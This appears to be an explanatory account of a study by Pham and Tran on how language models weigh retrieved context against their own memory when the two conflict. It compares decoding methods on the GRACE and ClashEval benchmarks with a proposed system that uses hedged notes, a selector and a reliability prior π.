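| AdaCAD | 66.8 | −61.5 | – | – |
| Astute RAG | 21.5 | −8.9 | 40.1 | −8.4 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | 1.2 | −1.5 |
| Notes and selector | 57.6 | −4.1 | 64.3 | 17.9 |

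None of the existing methods scored well on both right and wrong contexts. AdaCAD, for example, was the best on right contexts but among the worst on wrong ones. However, GRACE favours methods that use the model's memory, because many of its false facts are implausible. In one, Vladimir Lenin is the author of *The Double Helix*, and George Washington is the false answer to 101 of the 675 questions.

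### What AdaCAD's weight responds to

To test whether AdaCAD's weight is independent of whether memory is right, the researchers recorded the weight at the first word of the answer when the context was wrong. In Llama, it averaged 0.375 when memory was right and 0.367 when memory was wrong, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.022 to 0.037. In Qwen, both averages were 0.169.

These figures show that, when the context is wrong, the weight does not depend on whether memory is right. Testing the theory requires comparing conflicts where only the context is right with conflicts where only memory is right, a comparison Pham and Tran do not report. They do report that the weight was somewhat higher on wrong contexts than on right ones, enough to make it a weak detector of wrong contexts. Part of that difference must arise because right contexts often agree with memory. If some of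 it remained among conflicts alone, a large divergence would be a reason to trust the context less, whereas AdaCAD gives the context more influence when the divergence is large.

Jiang and colleagues made the comparison that the theory needs, and found that confidence was a better guide than divergence. Checking whether the two predictions had different top tokens distinguished the two kinds of conflict barely better than chance. Disagreement is therefore poor evidence about which source is right, though it may carry some information. The theory doesn't cover weights based on entropy, such as CK-PLUG's, because entropy can differ between the two sources.

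The next table covers the 267 questions that Llama answered correctly without a context, here asked with a wrong one.

| Method | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 19.9% | 68.2% | 12.0% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| Notes and selector | 16.5% | 51.3% | 32.2% |

CAD and AdaCAD gave about as many correct answers as the plain reader. Their extra errors replaced abstentions rather than correct answers. When the same questions came with correct contexts, AdaCAD answered 92.8% correctly and the plain reader 81.1%.

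Pham and Tran attribute the extra errors to amplifying the context, but the prompts also differed. The plain reader's prompt instructed the model to reply "INSUFFICIENT" if neither source supported an answer, whereas the decoding methods used AdaCAD's own prompts, so some of the difference in abstentions may come from the wording. Errors also did not simply increase with amplification. CAD made fewer errors than AdaCAD, even though CAD's weight was fixed at 1 and AdaCAD's cannot exceed 0.69 in this implementation. This may be because CAD garbled more of its replies, since the scoring counts a reply that names no answer as an abstention.

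### Notes, hedges and a selector

The proposed system leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds two small trained components. It answers a question in four steps.

1. The model sees the question and the context facts and writes up to eight notes from its own knowledge. A note can confirm or contradict a fact in the context, add a related fact, or supply a missing link. The model does this once with ordinary decoding and five times with sampling, and the system counts how many of the six runs produced each note.
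2. A small network estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful. The system converts this estimate into a hedge: "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
3. The model reads the question, the unedited context and the hedged notes. It reports separately what the context says and what it knows, as in "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y."
4. A classifier, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The system adjusts the candidates that came from the context for π, then gives the most probable answer if its probability is above one half. Otherwise it abstains.

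The hedges reflect usefulness as well as belief. If p is the probability that a note is true, the system sets its stated confidence c by

logit(c) = logit(p) + log(value of a true note / cost of a false note)

where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]. A true and useful note is worth 2 and a false one costs 1, so a useful note with an even chance of being true gets a confidence of 0.67 and the wording "I believe". A true but peripheral note is worth only 0.25, so one with an even chance gets 0.2.

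The researchers chose notes after simpler approaches failed. The model separated true context facts from false ones well when asked to check each one, but deleting the facts it rejected helped no more than deleting facts at random. With a link in the reasoning missing, the model tended to reply that it lacked information. Labelling each context fact with the model's degree of belief lowered scores by 1 to 4 points, because a low rating could mean either that the fact was false or that the model had never encountered it.

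The selector's adjustment for π is

logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) + logit(π) − logit(π₀)

where π₀ is the prior in its training data, which the researchers set at 0.25. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same correction for medical classifiers. Suppose the selector gives the context answer a probability of 30% and the memory answer 60%. If the user sets π to 0.9, the odds of the context answer rise 27-fold and its probability becomes 92%. At π = 0.1, its probability falls to about 13%.

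The adjustment is exact only under label shift and only if the selector's probabilities are already accurate. It also leaves the memory answer at 60%, which is impossible if the conflicting answer is 92% likely. Bayes' rule would lower the memory answer to about 7%. When the two probabilities are closer, the system can therefore keep a memory answer that Bayes' rule would reject. The prompt in the third step also adds its own prior, because it includes the statement that the retrieved facts "are usually right", whatever value of π the user has chosen.

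### Where the improvement comes from

Across all four kinds of context, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method, USC. With Llama, it scored 35.0, compared with 27.5 for the best existing method, the plain reader. The next table shows the effect of removing one component at a time.

| Version of the system | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45.3 | 35.0 |
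| Without notes | 23.6 | 20.6 |
| Every note worded "I am confident" | 38.3 | 25.7 |
| Without the five sampled runs | 41.6 | 31.7 |
| Without the selector | 35.6 | 26.1 |

The notes contributed most. When the context was wrong, the plain reader with Qwen correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it could answer from memory, although its prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. With notes, the figure was 67.0%. So the model rarely used its knowledge unless a separate step brought it out.

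It is harder to see how much π contributes. Pham and Tran mixed right and wrong contexts in several proportions, set π to the true share each time, and compared the system with the existing method that did best on that mixture. The system was never significantly worse. But the scores on right and wrong contexts can also be used to calculate how it would have done with π left at 0.25, and the results for Qwen are shown here.

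| Share of right contexts | Best existing method | System, π left at 0.25 | System, π set to the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 23 | 24 |
| 25% | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 16 | 41 | 37 |
| 75% | 39 | 53 | 51 |
| 90% | 59 | 60 | 62 |
| 99% | 70 | 64 | 72 |

When π is left unchanged, the system is itself a fixed rule, yet it beats the best existing method on every mixture except the last. Setting π correctly raised the score when nearly all contexts were right or nearly all were wrong, but lowered it when half or three quarters were right. The same happened with Llama, which scored 23 when half the contexts were right but would have scored 27 with π unchanged.

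The reason may be that 0.25 is the wrong starting value. π is the chance that an answer given by the context is right. In GRACE, a quarter of the contexts are right, a quarter give no answer, and a quarter contain both the right answer and a false one. If the reader chose evenly between competing facts, about half of the answers that the contexts give would be right. Starting from 0.25 would then make the system trust the context too much whenever π rises.

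The two-voiced answer is useful even when the selector chooses badly. When the context was wrong, the plain reader with Qwen gave a false answer without warning 69.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the new system, which more often answered correctly, abstained or reported a conflict. It also raised a false alarm on 12.7% of correct contexts. The researchers did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether people would act on such warnings.

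### Failures outside the benchmark

Pham and Tran registered their predictions and then ran the frozen system on ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer. With Qwen, the system scored much better than the plain reader on altered documents (−36.1 versus −71.7) and only slightly worse on unaltered ones (83.2 versus 84.6). Its total score was level with that of Astute RAG, which did far worse on unaltered documents (57.8).

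With Llama, the new system scored −29.1 overall, ahead of the plain reader (−40.2) and CK-PLUG (−41.3) but behind GenRead (−9.5). GenRead abstained on 62% of the questions, which raises the score when most documents are wrong. On unaltered documents, GenRead scored −9.1 and the new system scored 44.8. The new system also beat the plain reader by abstaining more rather than by judging better. On altered documents, it answered 51% of the questions and got 88% of those answers wrong, while the plain reader answered 80% and got 84% of those wrong. On unaltered documents, the new system scored 30 points below the plain reader.

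Part of that loss came from a bug in the code. Llama often wrote answers such as "Piqray | 300 MG", and the system kept only the text before the bar, losing the dose. The selector was also badly calibrated. It gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. Setting π to the true share of right contexts in ClashEval barely helped. The researchers had trained the selector on isolated facts from Wikidata, while ClashEval uses prose passages with altered numbers, dates and names, so the two datasets differed in more than that share.

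With Qwen, the system scored 2.0 on 1,000 questions about housing law, while the plain reader scored 11.4. Without documents, Qwen answered 60.5% of these questions wrongly, and the researchers conclude that it had no useful knowledge to contribute. However, the system gave false answers about as often as the plain reader (18.0% and 17.6%). It abstained more, and its share of correct answers was 20.0%, compared with 29.0% for the plain reader. Raising π to 0.99 brought the system's score back up to 8.8. The system therefore lost points mainly because it gave the documents too little weight, not because it asserted false memories.

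Consistent errors in memory are harder to catch. In one test, all six runs named John Maynard Smith as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser instead of Niko Tinbergen, and their agreement made the false answer look reliable. Facts that change over time cause a similar problem. On questions about organisations, including their owners and chief executives, the Qwen system scored 16.1 points below the plain reader when the context was right, in some cases because it used an outdated memory instead.

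### Who does the judging

Changing π adds the same amount to the log odds of every context answer, whether the source is an official record or a joke. This uniform shift is useful if the user knows how reliable the documents are. The evidence for reason-sensitive reliance comes from the notes. At a single setting of π, the system with Qwen gained 82 points over the plain reader on GRACE's wrong contexts and lost 6 on the right ones. A uniform shift toward memory would probably not gain so much while losing so little.

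The language model does part of this judging. In one sample, it noted that the false fact was wrong in 78.4% of wrong contexts and supplied the correct value in 37.3%. The trained components then set how much weight those notes receive. Without the selector, Qwen's own conclusion still scored higher than every existing method, while Llama's scored slightly below the plain reader. Huang and colleagues found a similar split: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did better when they weighed the sources themselves, and Llama-3-8B did better under an external rule. A stronger model may therefore have less need for a selector or external rule, but it still needs a step that includes its own knowledge in the comparison.

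The system has much less evidence about the context. GRACE's facts come without authors or dates, and the selector has no measure of a source's past accuracy, so the user has to account for all of these when setting π. Pham and Tran suggest 0.25 for unverified documents, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for a curated collection. Statistical methods such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimate how class shares have changed after deployment, and a similar method might estimate π. But an estimate based on the selector's probabilities would be skewed by errors in those probabilities, which were large on ClashEval.

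With a separate prior for each source, a model could rely on a document more or less depending on where it came from. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this in search by multiplying a document's relevance by a reliability value, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.40 for text written by users. The researchers chose these values by hand for each type of source, so a careless journal article gets the same value as a careful one.

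*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) estimates each source's reliability from the sources' answers to many factual questions, without needing anyone to label those answers. The method takes a weighted vote among the sources on each question, rates every source by its agreement with the winning answers, and repeats the vote with the new weights until the weights stabilize. However, sources that copy the same false claim could outvote an accurate one and then gain weight for agreeing with each other.
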